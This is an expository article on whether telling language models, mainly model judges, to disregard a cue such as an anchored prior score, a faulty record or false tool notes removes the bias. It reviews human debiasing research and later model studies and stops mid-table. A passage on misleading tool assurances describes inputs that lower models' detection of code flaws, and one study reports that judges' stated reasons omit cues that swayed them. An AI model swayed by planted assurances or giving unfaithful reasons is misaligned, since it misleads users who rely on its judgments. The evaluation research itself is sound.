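# Whether telling a language model to disregard a known bias removes it

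## The four conditions for correcting an unwanted influence

Instructed correction is an attempt to remove a bias from a language model's answers by telling the model about the bias or telling it to disregard something. The instruction doesn't change the material that causes the bias or the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text. People who use language models as graders, advisers or forecasters often rely on such instructions because they take only a sentence to write and need no technical skill. Trial judges have long given jurors similar instructions to disregard something they have just heard.

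A researcher might use a language model to score several thousand student essays. Her prompt (the text the model receives before it answers) contains an essay, a marking scheme and a request for a score from 1 to 10. It also contains a line from an earlier round of marking: "Previous judge's score: 9." She adds, "Ignore the previous score and judge the essay on its merits."

The model in this example is a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. The stray 9 is a cue, a feature that should not affect the answer but does. Her added sentence is a bias warning, an instruction that comes before the answer and either names a bias or tells the model not to let something influence it. She could instead use self-critique, letting the model give its score and then asking it to check that score for bias and revise it if necessary. Or she could use blinding, which here means deleting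 the line about the earlier judge from every prompt so that the model has nothing to disregard. There seems to be little reason to prefer a warning when blinding is easy, but blinding is often hard because the cue may run through the whole essay, as a writer's dialect does, or lie in the model's own preferences.

Suppose the model gives the essay a 6 without the stray line and an 8 with it. After the warning, the score might drop to 6, as the researcher wants. It might instead drop only to 7 (an undercorrection), drop to 5 (an overcorrection), or stay at 8. Psychologists have seen all four outcomes in people.

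### Mental contamination

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke surveyed experiments in which researchers warned people about an influence on their judgment and then checked whether they escaped it. According to the passages of that survey in the blog post *Overcoming Bias*, the warning removed the influence in some studies, but in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all. Wilson and Brekke argued that the results varied because correction depends on several conditions at once, any of which may be missing.

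*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) defines mental contamination as mental processing, unconscious or beyond the person's control, that results in judgments, emotions or behaviour the person does not want. In the paper's example, Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm, interviews a young African-American attorney, finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race influenced her judgment. She cannot find out by examining her impression of him, because people often know what they think of someone without knowing how they came to think it.

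Ms. Green can correct her judgment only if four conditions hold, in order. First, she must be aware of the unwanted influence, or she has no reason to change anything. Second, she must be motivated to correct it. An interviewer who notices the influence but thinks it is harmless or justified won't change her judgment.

Next she needs to know the direction and size of the bias, or she may correct her judgment wrongly. If she underestimates the influence, she raises her opinion of the candidate by too little (insufficient correction). If she overestimates it, she ends up more favourable than she would have been towards an identical white candidate (excessive correction). If race played no part in her impression, any adjustment is an unnecessary correction that makes a sound judgment worse.

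The last condition is ability. She needs enough control over her response to change it. Gilbert and Osborne (1989), in *Thinking Backward*, studied how distraction can take away this control. People whose attention is on other tasks often fail to use what they know about a situation to correct their impression of the person in it. In one experiment, they made the correction once they were no longer busy, but another experiment showed that this later correction was not inevitable.

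The effect of a missing condition therefore depends on which one is missing. Without awareness, motivation or ability, the original bias remains. Someone who has all three but misjudges the bias's direction or size can introduce a new error. This could happen with the researcher's prompt, "Ignore the previous score", because it identifies a cue and calls for effort without specifying the direction or size of the cue's influence.

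### Correcting for the bias one believes in

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's flexible correction model has requirements close to Wilson and Brekke's. According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), people must be motivated and able to look for a bias, find a possible source, have a theory of the bias's direction and size, and be motivated and able to correct on the basis of that theory. The model adds that people correct for the bias they believe they have, and that belief may be wrong. People who overestimate a bias overcorrect, people who correct for a bias that does not exist create one, and people who have the direction backwards make the original bias worse.

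Petty and his co-authors tested this on students at Ohio State University. In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates read an interview in which the speaker either praised Ohio State over its rival, the University of Michigan, or did the reverse. They then read a speech by the same person in favour of compulsory examinations for final-year students. Just before giving their opinion of the examinations, half of them read a request not to let "non-speech factors", such as their opinion of the speaker, influence their ratings.

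Students who did not get the request leaned towards the likable speaker's proposal. On a standardised scale centred near zero, their average attitude was 0.18 after the likable speaker and −0.35 after the dislikable one. Among those who got the request, the averages were −0.07 and 0.23, so the preference slightly reversed. The strength of the speaker's arguments mattered equally in both groups, which counts against the idea that the request simply made students weigh the arguments more carefully, though they had already finished reading the speech when they got the request.

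In the second experiment, half of the 56 students had reason and opportunity to think hard, because they were told the examinations might start the following year and had to remember only a one-digit number. The other half were told the examinations were ten years away and had to remember a seven-digit number. Without a request to be unbiased, the distracted students rated the proposal 12.14 on a scale from −16 to 16 when the speaker was likable and 6.00 when he was not, while the attentive students rated it 9.00 and 8.43. When asked to be unbiased, both groups corrected in much the same way, and across the two groups the proposal now scored higher with the dislikable speaker (11.64) than with the likable one (9.29). The attentive students had shown almost no bias to correct, so their correction led them to favour the speaker who had insulted them.

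The study had only 56 people across eight conditions, or about seven per condition. Its finding that attentive and distracted students corrected alike rests on the lack of a statistically significant difference between them, and a sample this small can easily miss a real difference. Still, the flexible correction model predicts the direction of the results, and no account on which instructions simply make people more accurate does.

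The same experiment also offers suggestive evidence about motivation. Partway through data collection, Michigan beat a previously undefeated Ohio State football team, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. Students who took part after the game reported making less effort to set aside their feelings about the speaker (4.9 on an 11-point scale, against 7.5 before it), and asking them to be unbiased had no effect on their opinions. The evidence is only suggestive because students were not randomly assigned to take part before or after the game. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may decline to correct for a dislike that is strong and feels justified.

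### Jurors who correct too little

The largest body of human evidence comes from mock trials. Volunteers read or watch a fictional case that includes evidence, often a past conviction or an illegal recording, that the judge rules inadmissible and tells them to disregard. They then vote on guilt. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 48 such studies, with 175 separate tests and 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the judge's instruction did not eliminate the shift. Volunteers complied better when the judge gave a reason for the ruling.

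Readers have interpreted these results differently. Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007), in *Criminological Highlights*, a digest of research for practitioners, stress that the instruction did not return verdicts to the level of jurors who had never heard the evidence. The legal scholar David Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, thinks lawyers and psychologists have made too much of that. He points out that comparing instructed jurors with jurors who never heard the evidence tests only whether the instruction works perfectly. Testing whether it works at all requires jurors who heard the evidence and got no instruction, and some of the best-known studies left that group out. He also quotes the pooled analysis's conclusion that the influence remaining after the instruction is small, although robust.

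Sklansky seems to be right on this point. Taken together, the mock-trial studies suggest undercorrection, meaning that the instruction reduces the influence of the evidence but doesn't remove it. Results vary widely, however. Among the 33 studies that Sklansky lists, some found full compliance and several found that the instruction backfired. In a study from the 1950s, mock jurors told to disregard the fact that the defendant in a car accident case was insured awarded more in damages than jurors who heard the same fact without the instruction.

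Motivation plausibly explains part of the variation in results. In one study on the list, by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, jurors disregarded a wiretap recording when they learned that it was unreliable, but did so less consistently when they learned that the police had obtained it illegally. An illegally obtained recording may still be accurate, so a juror who wants to reach the right verdict has some reason to consider it. The pooled analysis shows the same pattern across studies.

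Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, gave 624 online participants a murder case in which the defendant's old conviction was improperly mentioned. Participants who were also told to disregard it convicted at about the same rate as those who were not (p = 0.76), and the researchers present this as another failure of judicial instructions. But the old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts even without the instruction (p = 0.82). An instruction cannot remove a bias that is absent, so the result is weak evidence that such instructions fail, as they partly concede.

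### A reminder that reversed the bias

People can also go wrong in the opposite direction. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) used primes, which are words that bring an idea to mind and so influence a later judgment. The analysis covers 81 of the 83 students who took part. They first listened to tones, marked each as high or low, and wrote down the word that came before it. Four of those words were synonyms of "friendly" or "helpful" for some students and of "dishonourable" for others. Everyone then spent a while looking for two-digit numbers divisible by seven, so that the words would fade from memory. Half of the students then answered four questions about the tone task, such as whether they had been able to tell the tones apart. The questions only reminded them of the task, and nobody mentioned bias or asked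 for a correction.

Finally the students heard about Thomas, a research assistant with access to the faculty's desks, who passes examination questions to a friend in danger of failing. One can see Thomas as helpful or as dishonest. The students rated how likeable he was, on a scale where 9 is the most favourable answer:

| | After positive words | After negative words |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
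| Reminder of the tone task | 5.60 | 6.95 |

Without the reminder, students' opinions of Thomas shifted towards the words they had written down. With it, students who had written down words for dishonesty liked Thomas *better* than those who had written down words for kindness. Strack and colleagues had not predicted a full reversal, although earlier studies had found one in people who happened to remember the primes. When students described Thomas in their own words, the reminder cancelled the influence but did not reverse it. The exact figures deserve some caution because each group had about twenty students and priming research as a whole has since had trouble with replication.

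The proposed explanation distinguishes two ways of correcting a judgment. A person can recompute it from information the influence has not touched, if they have any. Or they can adjust the answer away from where the influence seems to have pushed it. Adjusting requires a belief about the influence's direction and strength, and a person who overestimates the strength will overcorrect. Recomputing gives the person a new view of Thomas, which should carry over to every related question, whereas adjusting changes one answer while the old impression continues to affect the others.

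Overshooting also occurs without primes. The same paper describes an earlier mock trial in which jurors who learned that some incriminating evidence was invalid judged the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it. *Overcorrection*, a study of how people add and then subtract information, reports an equivalent result in hiring, where a candidate with two good references and a bad one that turned out to be irrelevant got better evaluations than a candidate with only the two good references.

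People adjust too little for an illegal wiretap and too much for a bad reference. A plausible explanation is that they adjust too little when the material still seems relevant, and too much when they have come to see it as worthless or arbitrary. No single experiment here tests that explanation. If it is right, we can't assume that an instruction to disregard something errs on the side of caution.

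### What the conditions amount to in a model

Wilson and Brekke wrote about people, and words like "aware" and "motivated" suggest an inner life that a language model may not have. Researchers can leave that question open and treat each condition as a prediction about behaviour. They can test it by supplying what is missing in the prompt, or measuring whether it is already there, and seeing whether the bias changes.

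Measuring awareness requires testing separately whether a model can identify the cue and whether it can predict the cue's effect on its output. A model judge may correctly report that the prompt contains an earlier score of 9, yet wrongly predict that its own score would be the same without it. Ms. Green, similarly, knew the candidate's race but did not recognize its effect on her judgment. A researcher can also vary the warning. If "ignore the previous judge's score" reduces the bias and "be objective" does not, then identifying the cue contributed to the reduction.

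The motivation condition is awkward to apply to a language model, but we can test whether an instruction overrides competing tendencies from training, such as agreeing with the user, without claiming that the model wants anything. As in the wiretap experiment, the test would keep the cue fixed, make the instruction firmer or add a reason for it, and check whether the answers change. If they do, the model could already answer differently, but the weaker instruction was not enough to make it do so.

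Direction and size are easier to test in a model than in a person, because a researcher can measure the bias by running the same case hundreds of times with and without the cue. She can then ask the model which way the cue would push its score, and by how much, and compare the answer with the measurement. She can also put the true figure in the warning, or a false claim, such as telling the judge that high earlier scores lower its own scores. If the judge then gives even higher scores, it is correcting for the bias described in the warning rather than its actual bias, as the flexible correction model predicts people will do.

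A prompt can supply the other three conditions, but the model may still lack the ability to correct its answer. If the warning names the cue, gives its direction and size, and insists on a correction, and the score is still two points too high, the model probably can't disregard the cue. This is more likely still if a fresh copy of the model that never received the cue scores the essay correctly. A researcher can also check whether the model recomputed its score or only adjusted it, by asking for separate marks for evidence, structure and style alongside the overall mark. If the warning brings the overall mark down to 6 but the separate marks stay where the stray 9 had put them, the model has adjusted the overall mark and recomputed little else.

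### Whether the framework explains anything about models

The main objection is that an instruction might move a model's answers in the right direction without the model meeting any of the four conditions, because any change to the prompt can change the answer. Suppose that in the model's training text, sentences about fairness tend to come before moderate verdicts. Then "ignore the previous score" could lower an 8 to a 6 by making middling scores more likely. It could also raise a 4 to a 5 when a low earlier score had pulled the essay's score down. Both changes would look like corrections. The mistake would be visible only with an essay that deserves a 9, because the same warning would lower that score too.

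This objection is serious, and it may well be correct for any single result. It also applies to people, though to a lesser degree. Strack and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to tell directly which kind of correction a person has used, and Petty and colleagues do not expect people to be able to report how they made it. Sklansky describes a study in which mock jurors, after deliberating together, changed their verdicts in response to an instruction to disregard evidence, but did not change their private beliefs about the case. Psychologists therefore infer the four conditions from patterns in the answers when they study humans too.

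For models, the framework gives tentative predictions about which additions to a prompt will help. If telling a judge the direction of a bias reduces it more than naming the bias does, then a lack of information about direction was part of the problem, whatever goes on inside the model. If an irrelevant sentence of the same length and tone reduces the bias just as much, the four conditions don't explain that case.

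## How to measure whether an instruction worked, with anchoring as the example

A warning may move every score, not only the biased ones, so a researcher who wants to know whether it worked also has to test it on cases where there is no bias to correct.

Anchoring is a convenient bias to practise on because the cue and the answer are usually both numbers. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. In the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Typical guesses were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65. In a prompt, the anchor might be an earlier judge's score, someone's forecast or a stray figure.

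### Four scores instead of two

The test puts the same case to the model under four different prompts:

| | Cue absent | Cue present |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | A | B |
| Instruction | C | D |

Each letter is an average over many runs, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The original bias is the difference the cue makes without the instruction, E0 = B − A. The residual bias is the difference it makes with the instruction, E1 = D − C. The ratio E1/E0 is the share of the bias that remains.

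The student essay in the earlier example scored 6 on its own and 8 when the prompt contained a previous judge's 9, so E0 is 2. If the warning leaves the clean score at 6, the possible results are:

| Warned score with the cue | E1 | E1/E0 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 | The warning backfires |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | It does nothing |
| 7 | 1 | 0.5 | It undercorrects |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | It removes the bias |
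| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | It reverses the bias |

But the clean score may not stay at 6. A line about judging on the merits could make the model a harsher or more generous marker of every essay. This change, C − A, is the side effect on clean cases. Most people would probably compare the warned score with the original clean score, and that comparison mixes the side effect with the residual bias:

D − A = E1 + (C − A)

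Suppose the warning lowers every score by two points but doesn't reduce the effect of the stray 9. The essay's score falls from 8 to 6, where it should be, so the warning seems to have removed the bias entirely. Only the fourth prompt, which has the warning but no cue, would reveal that the same essay now gets a 4 instead of a 6.

The ratio means little when E0 is close to zero, as with the mock jurors whose verdicts the old conviction had not detectably shifted. It also describes an average, so if the warning leaves one essay's mark a point too high and pushes another's a point too low, the average residual bias is zero even though both marks are wrong. A researcher can detect such errors by counting how many individual answers the cue still changes and comparing that with how many change when she runs the same prompt twice.

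### A warning that seemed to halve the bias

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations of cue and warning, with and without each, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as it scored a single summary from 0 to 5. The cue was a block of metadata that labelled the summary a revision on its second attempt and gave it a prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. These scores were unrelated to the summary's quality, though nothing in the prompt revealed that. The warning told the model to use only the marking criteria and "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata." Another version of the prompt asked for chain of thought, with the model reasoning in writing about one criterion at a time before giving its score.

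| | Metadata absent | Metadata present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |
| Chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.) Someone who tested the warning only on prompts with metadata would have seen the score rise from 3.817 to 4.043. That narrows the gap to the original clean score of 4.245 from about 0.43 to 0.20, so the warning would seem to have removed roughly half the bias.

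The warning removed none of the bias. It raised GPT-4.1's scores by about a quarter of a point whether or not there was anything to disregard. The clean score rose by 0.255 to 4.500, and the metadata still lowers the summary's score by 0.457 points from there, so E1/E0 is 1.07. The 95% confidence intervals for the two differences overlap, so there is no good reason to think the warning made the bias worse either.

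Comparing only the cued scores is also misleading for chain of thought, because it hides an increase in the shift. The cued score hardly moved, from 3.817 to 3.825, but the clean score rose, so the shift grew by almost half. The interval for this shift (−0.703 to −0.565) is well clear of the one without any instruction.

Each row is based on 100 runs without the metadata and 400 with it. The averages are therefore precise, but they cover only one model marking one summary.

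### The anchor's presence and its size

Without the warning, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.267 for each extra point in the prior score. With it, the slope was −0.007, so the model's score no longer depended on whether the earlier judge had given a 1.0 or a 3.9. (Chain of thought nearly doubled the original slope, to 0.506.) But the metadata lowered the average score by as much with the warning as without it.

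If the relationship is roughly a straight line, then without the warning, a prior score of 1.0 put the summary about 0.8 points below its clean score, and a prior score of 3.9 put it only about 0.05 below. With the warning, it was about 0.45 points below in both cases. The average shift hides two opposite effects of the warning, which nearly halved the bias when the prior score was very low and created one when the prior score was close to the right answer.

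The effect that remains after the warning seems to come from the mere presence of the metadata. Several features of the block could make a judge harsher, since it marks the summary as a revision and every prior score is below the 4.0 needed for acceptance. On a creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and to 4.36 with the full metadata. The value of the prior score made almost no difference on that task, even without a warning. Kapetanovic and colleagues can't say which part of the block is responsible, because they had no matching block with an irrelevant number in it.

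Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, included controls of roughly this kind. They gave jokes, chatbot replies and summaries to three models that return a score or a choice without writing any text. Some prompts reported favourable or unfavourable feedback from a previous automated judge, and others had the same field with the feedback left unspecified. Favourable feedback produced higher ratings than unfavourable feedback in all nine combinations of model and task, by between 0.8 and 19.1 points on a 100-point scale. The format also had effects of its own, as an authorship field that named no source shifted one model's preference between two summaries by 4.7 points.

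When the models chose between two texts, the prompt included an instruction to judge only the text and described reader feedback as separate metadata. Moving the endorsement of 80% of earlier readers from one joke to the other still changed the choice of one model, Perplexity Decider, on 40% of pairs, while repeating an identical request changed it on fewer than 0.1%. The remaining bias was therefore large. But because every such prompt carried the instruction, the experiment measured the bias with the instruction (E1) and not without it (E0), so we cannot tell whether the instruction reduced it.

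### A contrasting result on industrial data

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried their warning on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had classified each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The first test used 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 classified each one with and without metadata giving one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random.

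| | Accuracy without the wrong label | Accuracy with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 76.26% | 68.49% | −7.76 |
| Warning | 74.43% | 74.43% | 0.00 |
| Chain of thought | 68.04% | 62.56% | −5.48 |

In the four-cell test, the warning reduced the average bias to zero but also lowered accuracy on clean cases by 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the remaining bias runs from −5.02 to 4.58, so a moderate loss from the bias could remain. However, the improvement over the unwarned prompts is unlikely to be due to chance.

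The net change of zero also leaves out individual errors. With the warning, GPT-4.1 classified 163 messages correctly when no label was shown, but it switched to the wrong label on seven of them once that label appeared. Because the total number of correct answers stayed the same, at least seven other messages must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably random variation between runs. Without the warning, 17 of 167 messages had switched to the wrong label, so the warning prevented more than half of these errors but not all.

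A second test used 222 messages that the older classifier had mislabeled, and the metadata now showed the classifier's actual wrong label. Without any instruction, GPT-4.1 labeled 21.6% of them correctly when it saw no earlier label and 11.3% when it saw the wrong one. With the warning, the figures were 29.7% and 22.5%. The loss from seeing the wrong label therefore fell from 10.4 points to 7.2, a difference of only about seven messages, and about 70% of the bias remained. Comparing 22.5% with the original 21.6% would again wrongly suggest that the bias had vanished.

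### What could explain the difference

The same warning, given to the same model, produced no reduction on the summary, a small reduction on the messages the classifier got wrong, and complete removal of the average loss on the messages it got right. The summary may have been an unlucky choice. The main experiment, which included no warnings, shows how much anchoring varies from case to case. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models mark 20 texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Another model had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional, and the prior scores were random numbers below 4.

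The metadata lowered the average marks given by seven of the eight judges, by between 0.03 points (Llama-3.3-70B) and 0.71 points (Claude-4.5-Sonnet). It had no clear effect on the eighth, Llama-3.1-8B. Across all the judges, the average drop was 0.34 points on factual answers but only 0.05 on code review. GPT-4.1's average shift over the 20 texts was −0.411, close to the −0.429 on the summary, so the summary was typical in how strongly the metadata affected it. Nobody has tested whether it was also typical in its response to a warning.

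Another explanation is that the presence of a prior score and its value have different effects. On the summary, the warning stopped the value from mattering but left a general drop in marks. That drop counts as bias when the answer is a score, but when the answer is one of three labels, accuracy suffers mainly from a pull towards the label in the metadata. The warning had removed this kind of pull on the summary. A tendency to judge more severely might also have had little effect on accuracy, because all 219 messages were drifting or prohibited.

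This fits two of the results but not the third. On the messages the classifier got wrong, the metadata made GPT-4.1 more likely to repeat the wrong label by 15.8 points without the warning and by 7.7 points with it. But GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label for 66% of these messages without having seen it, so the metadata reinforced an answer the model already tended to give. The randomly chosen labels, in contrast, usually contradicted the model's own answer, which was usually right. A warning may work better when the model can get a firm answer from the material itself.

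*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, provides some support for this. On general-knowledge questions, the anchor had no effect on the model's typical answer. On questions about invented quantities, the model's answer was roughly the anchor, and labelling the task as an anchoring experiment did not help. But the study points out that the anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may be sensible. The useful cases are those in between, where a model has partial knowledge. One could test the explanation by sorting messages by how consistently the model classifies them without any cue, then running the warning on them.

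### Earlier experiments with anchors

Most earlier research measured the effect of the anchor's size. The usual measure is the anchoring index:

(answer after the high anchor − answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the answers don't depend on which anchor the model saw, and 1 means they move as far as the anchors do. A warning that raises every score equally doesn't affect the index, because the increase cancels out in the subtraction. But the index also can't detect a shift caused by the mere presence of an anchor. Judged by the index alone, the warning would have looked completely successful on GPT-4.1's summary.

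Even by this more forgiving measure, instructions did badly in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024). The study used questions from a forecasting game, such as the temperature in Ottawa on the coming Sunday. For 12 of the questions, the prompt contained a high or a low forecast from a supposed expert, and one version of the prompt told the model to ignore it. With GPT-4, the instruction narrowed the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers on six questions, widened it on five and left one unchanged. With GPT-4o, it widened the gap on nine of the 12. On what appears to be the Ottawa question, where the forecasts were 16 degrees apart, GPT-4's average answers were 12.7 degrees apart without the instruction and 13.9 with it. If a model follows the forecast after being told to ignore it, the instruction has failed, even though following an expert's forecast could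 otherwise be reasonable.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested vaguer instructions. They wrote 100 questions with anchors and found clear anchoring on between 22% and 61% of them, depending on the model. They then tried remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully and cautiously slightly increased anchoring, from 34.7% to 36.8% of questions for Llama and from 40% to 43% for Qwen. Letting them refine their answers in a second turn raised it more, to 38.4% and 48%. The most successful remedy, which had the model set out a standard for its answer before giving one, cut Llama's figure to 24.7% but did not lower Qwen's.

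The two models that reason at length before answering were the least anchored of the 11 in that study, which suggests that more reasoning helps. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing reasoning models with closely related models that don't reason, or with the same model with its reasoning switched off. Across six biases, the reasoning models were no less biased, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias within any one model. So the chain-of-thought result on the summary may be extreme, but it is not an exception to an otherwise reliable remedy.

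Kraishan did find one instruction that may help. It asked the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering, which draws attention to the anchor instead of away from it. Anchoring fell on all five test questions, but with so few questions the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

### Misleading records and tool reports

In these experiments the anchor was usually a bare number or label, and the model had no particular reason to distrust it. Model judges also work from records and reports that are mostly right, where disregarding everything would be a mistake. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four judges to check answers that cited internet standards documents. The error to catch was citing a document that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, and some prompts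 also included a line from an amendment record. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed some replaced documents as still in force. One version of the prompt added a true warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements.

The first three columns of figures show how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught. The last three show false alarms on 48 correct answers, which cited documents that newer documents had updated but not replaced. The record was right in all 48 cases.

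| Judge | Caught: no record | Caught: record | Caught: record and warning | False alarms: no record | False alarms: record | False alarms: record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

For three of the four judges, the warning restored nearly all the catches lost to the faulty record. The fourth, Claude, had fewer catches to recover, and its improvement is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the false alarms also came back where the record was right. The warning should have changed little in those cases if the judges had weighed the record against the documents case by case. They seem instead to have gone back to judging from the documents alone. The warning therefore removed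 the bias from the faulty record but overcorrected, because the judges also discounted correct information they should have used. Some of the false alarms are debatable, since an updated document can introduce a new version of a protocol that a reader might reasonably prefer.

The fourth cell is missing here because a warning about a record makes no sense in a prompt without one. Even so, a general increase in suspicion is an unlikely explanation, because false alarms about replacement stayed at or below one in 48 on other correct answers. Those answers cited either the newer document or the older one at a date before it was replaced.

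Shah and colleagues point out that their warning, unlike the one about prior scores, named a specific and true defect, and that the judges had the contradicting evidence in front of them. Either difference could help explain why their warning worked and the other didn't. A further comparison suggests that the record's credibility mattered. Presenting the same line as an unverified note from an automated tagger helped Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude about as much as the warning did, while changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" helped much less. The earlier mock-trial research is similar in one respect, since jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason for disregarding evidence.

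Having specific evidence in view is not enough by itself, however. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in computer code with the help of notes from an analysis program. Some of the notes contained false assurances that a missing safety check was present. The models could have seen from the code that the check was missing, yet the false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The most promising instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but the improvement did not replicate on new code. Anyone who tries several wordings and keeps the best one should expect something like this, because part of its advantage is luck. The four-cell test therefore needs cases that were not used to choose the wording.

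Checking each note against the code in a separate call to the model, then showing the auditing model which claims had failed, still worked on fresh code. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. The method goes beyond instructed correction because it gives the auditing model new information about the misleading material.

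### Asking for several estimates

If instructions to disregard an anchor are unreliable, a user might ask for a different form of answer instead. People's accuracy can improve when they average several guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a version of this on models by asking for five weighted estimates in a single response and taking the weighted average. The questions had factual answers, and each anchor was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, presented as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index used logarithms to measure proportional differences.

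With Qwen3-8B, the index fell from 0.946 to 0.338. This means the high anchor had produced estimates about 2.15 times as large as the low anchor did, and with five estimates the factor was 1.3. With gpt-oss-120b, the index rose from 0.039 to 0.197, and the factor rose from 1.03 to 1.17. The remaining bias is therefore about a third of the original for Qwen3-8B and five times the original for gpt-oss-120b, although the second ratio is large mainly because there was so little anchoring to begin with. Neither change was formally tested.

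The opposite results are less surprising given how the method works. A model writes all five estimates in one response, so each can depend on the anchor and on the estimates before it, whereas the errors in five independent guesses might cancel. The request can also make answers less accurate when there is no anchor. When Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, the correct answer was 100%, and asking for five estimates moved the model's answer about 10 percentage points further from it.

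Lou and Sun got better results with GPT-4 when they included both the high and the low forecast in the prompt. On what appears to be the Ottawa question, the model's average answer was 68.5 degrees, compared with 68 when it saw neither forecast. But this worked only when the two forecasts shifted the answer in opposite directions. On a question where GPT-4 answered 6 unaided and either forecast alone raised its answer to 9 or more, including both produced an answer of 10. Choosing anchors that cancel out therefore requires knowing roughly what the model would answer without them, which means running the prompt with neither anchor.

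## Awareness: naming the bias to a model judge

The anchoring warnings identified the line of the prompt that the model should disregard. No single line contains a scholarly manner or a confident tone, so correcting for these cues depends more on awareness of the bias, the first of Wilson and Brekke's conditions. Judges show little sign of this awareness unprompted. According to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels that give an answer's source or date shift judges' verdicts but rarely appear in their written reasons.

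The obvious remedy is to name the bias in the prompt. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried this on three judges: Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each judged 500 cases for each of seven biases. One of these was position bias, on which the results were mixed. The other six cues all make the worse answer look better:

| Bias | How the cue enters the case |
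|---|---|
| Verbosity | The right answer to a maths problem is a bare number, while the wrong one shows its working |
| Bandwagon | A line claims that 90% of people believe the worse answer is better |
| Sentiment | The right answer has a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong ones a happy tone |
| Authority | The wrong answer cites invented studies in academic language, while the right one is plain or casual |
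| Confidence | The wrong answer is "an indisputable fact", while the right one is hedged |
| Formatting | The wrong maths solution has headings, typeset equations and a boxed result, while the right one is plain text |

The first three sets come from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025). For the other three, Yin and colleagues had a language model rewrite both answers without changing their facts, and they checked 50 cases of each kind by hand.

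The experiment compared four procedures. The baseline prompt asked for the correct answer and included a vague warning to avoid bias. The second procedure replaced that warning with one about the specific bias. For authority bias, the new warning described the tendency to favour scholarly-sounding answers, pointed out that fake citations don't make an answer more correct, and told the judge not to penalise an answer for sounding unsure. Because this warning tells the judge which way the bias runs as well as that it exists, the experiment doesn't isolate Wilson and Brekke's first condition, awareness.

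In the third procedure, self-critique, the judge answered the standard prompt, examined its own verdict for the named bias, and then judged again using that analysis. The fourth procedure was the same, except that an external critic examined the verdict. This critic was a small model that Yang and colleagues had trained to detect verbosity, position, bandwagon and sentiment bias.

### Warning before the judgment and critique after it

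The figures are percentages of cases in which the judge chose the right answer.

| Judge and procedure | Verbosity | Bandwagon | Sentiment | Authority | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: standard | 94.0 | 95.4 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| Claude: warning | 95.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| Claude: self-critique | 98.6 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
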